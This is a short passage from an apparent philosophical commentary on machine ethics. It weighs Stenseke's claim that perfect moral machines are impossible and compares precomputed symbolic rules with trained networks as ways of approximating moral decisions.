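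Symbolic programs can also do much of their work in advance. Engineers can prove properties of a policy before anyone uses it, and a committee can replace a long calculation with a rule. Stenseke points out that such rules are quick only because someone has already done the reasoning or gained the experience behind them. Trusting them involves what he calls "optimistic conservatism", since a rule that has worked well may still be worse than one nobody has tried. The same is true of a network trained on past decisions. When norms change, updating the network also requires repeating at least some of the training.

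Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. He is right if a perfect machine must find the best action in every possible situation within a reasonable time, but this limit applies to networks as much as to rules. A robot with four possible actions can still check all 64 ordered plans. In *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025), he argues for developing moral machines "bottom-up", by which he means paying close attention to the human practices in which they will work. Designers can do that with soft or hard computing. The complexity results are a good reason to approximate when a problem is large, but they give no general reason to prefer a network's approximations to those of a simple rule or a short search.
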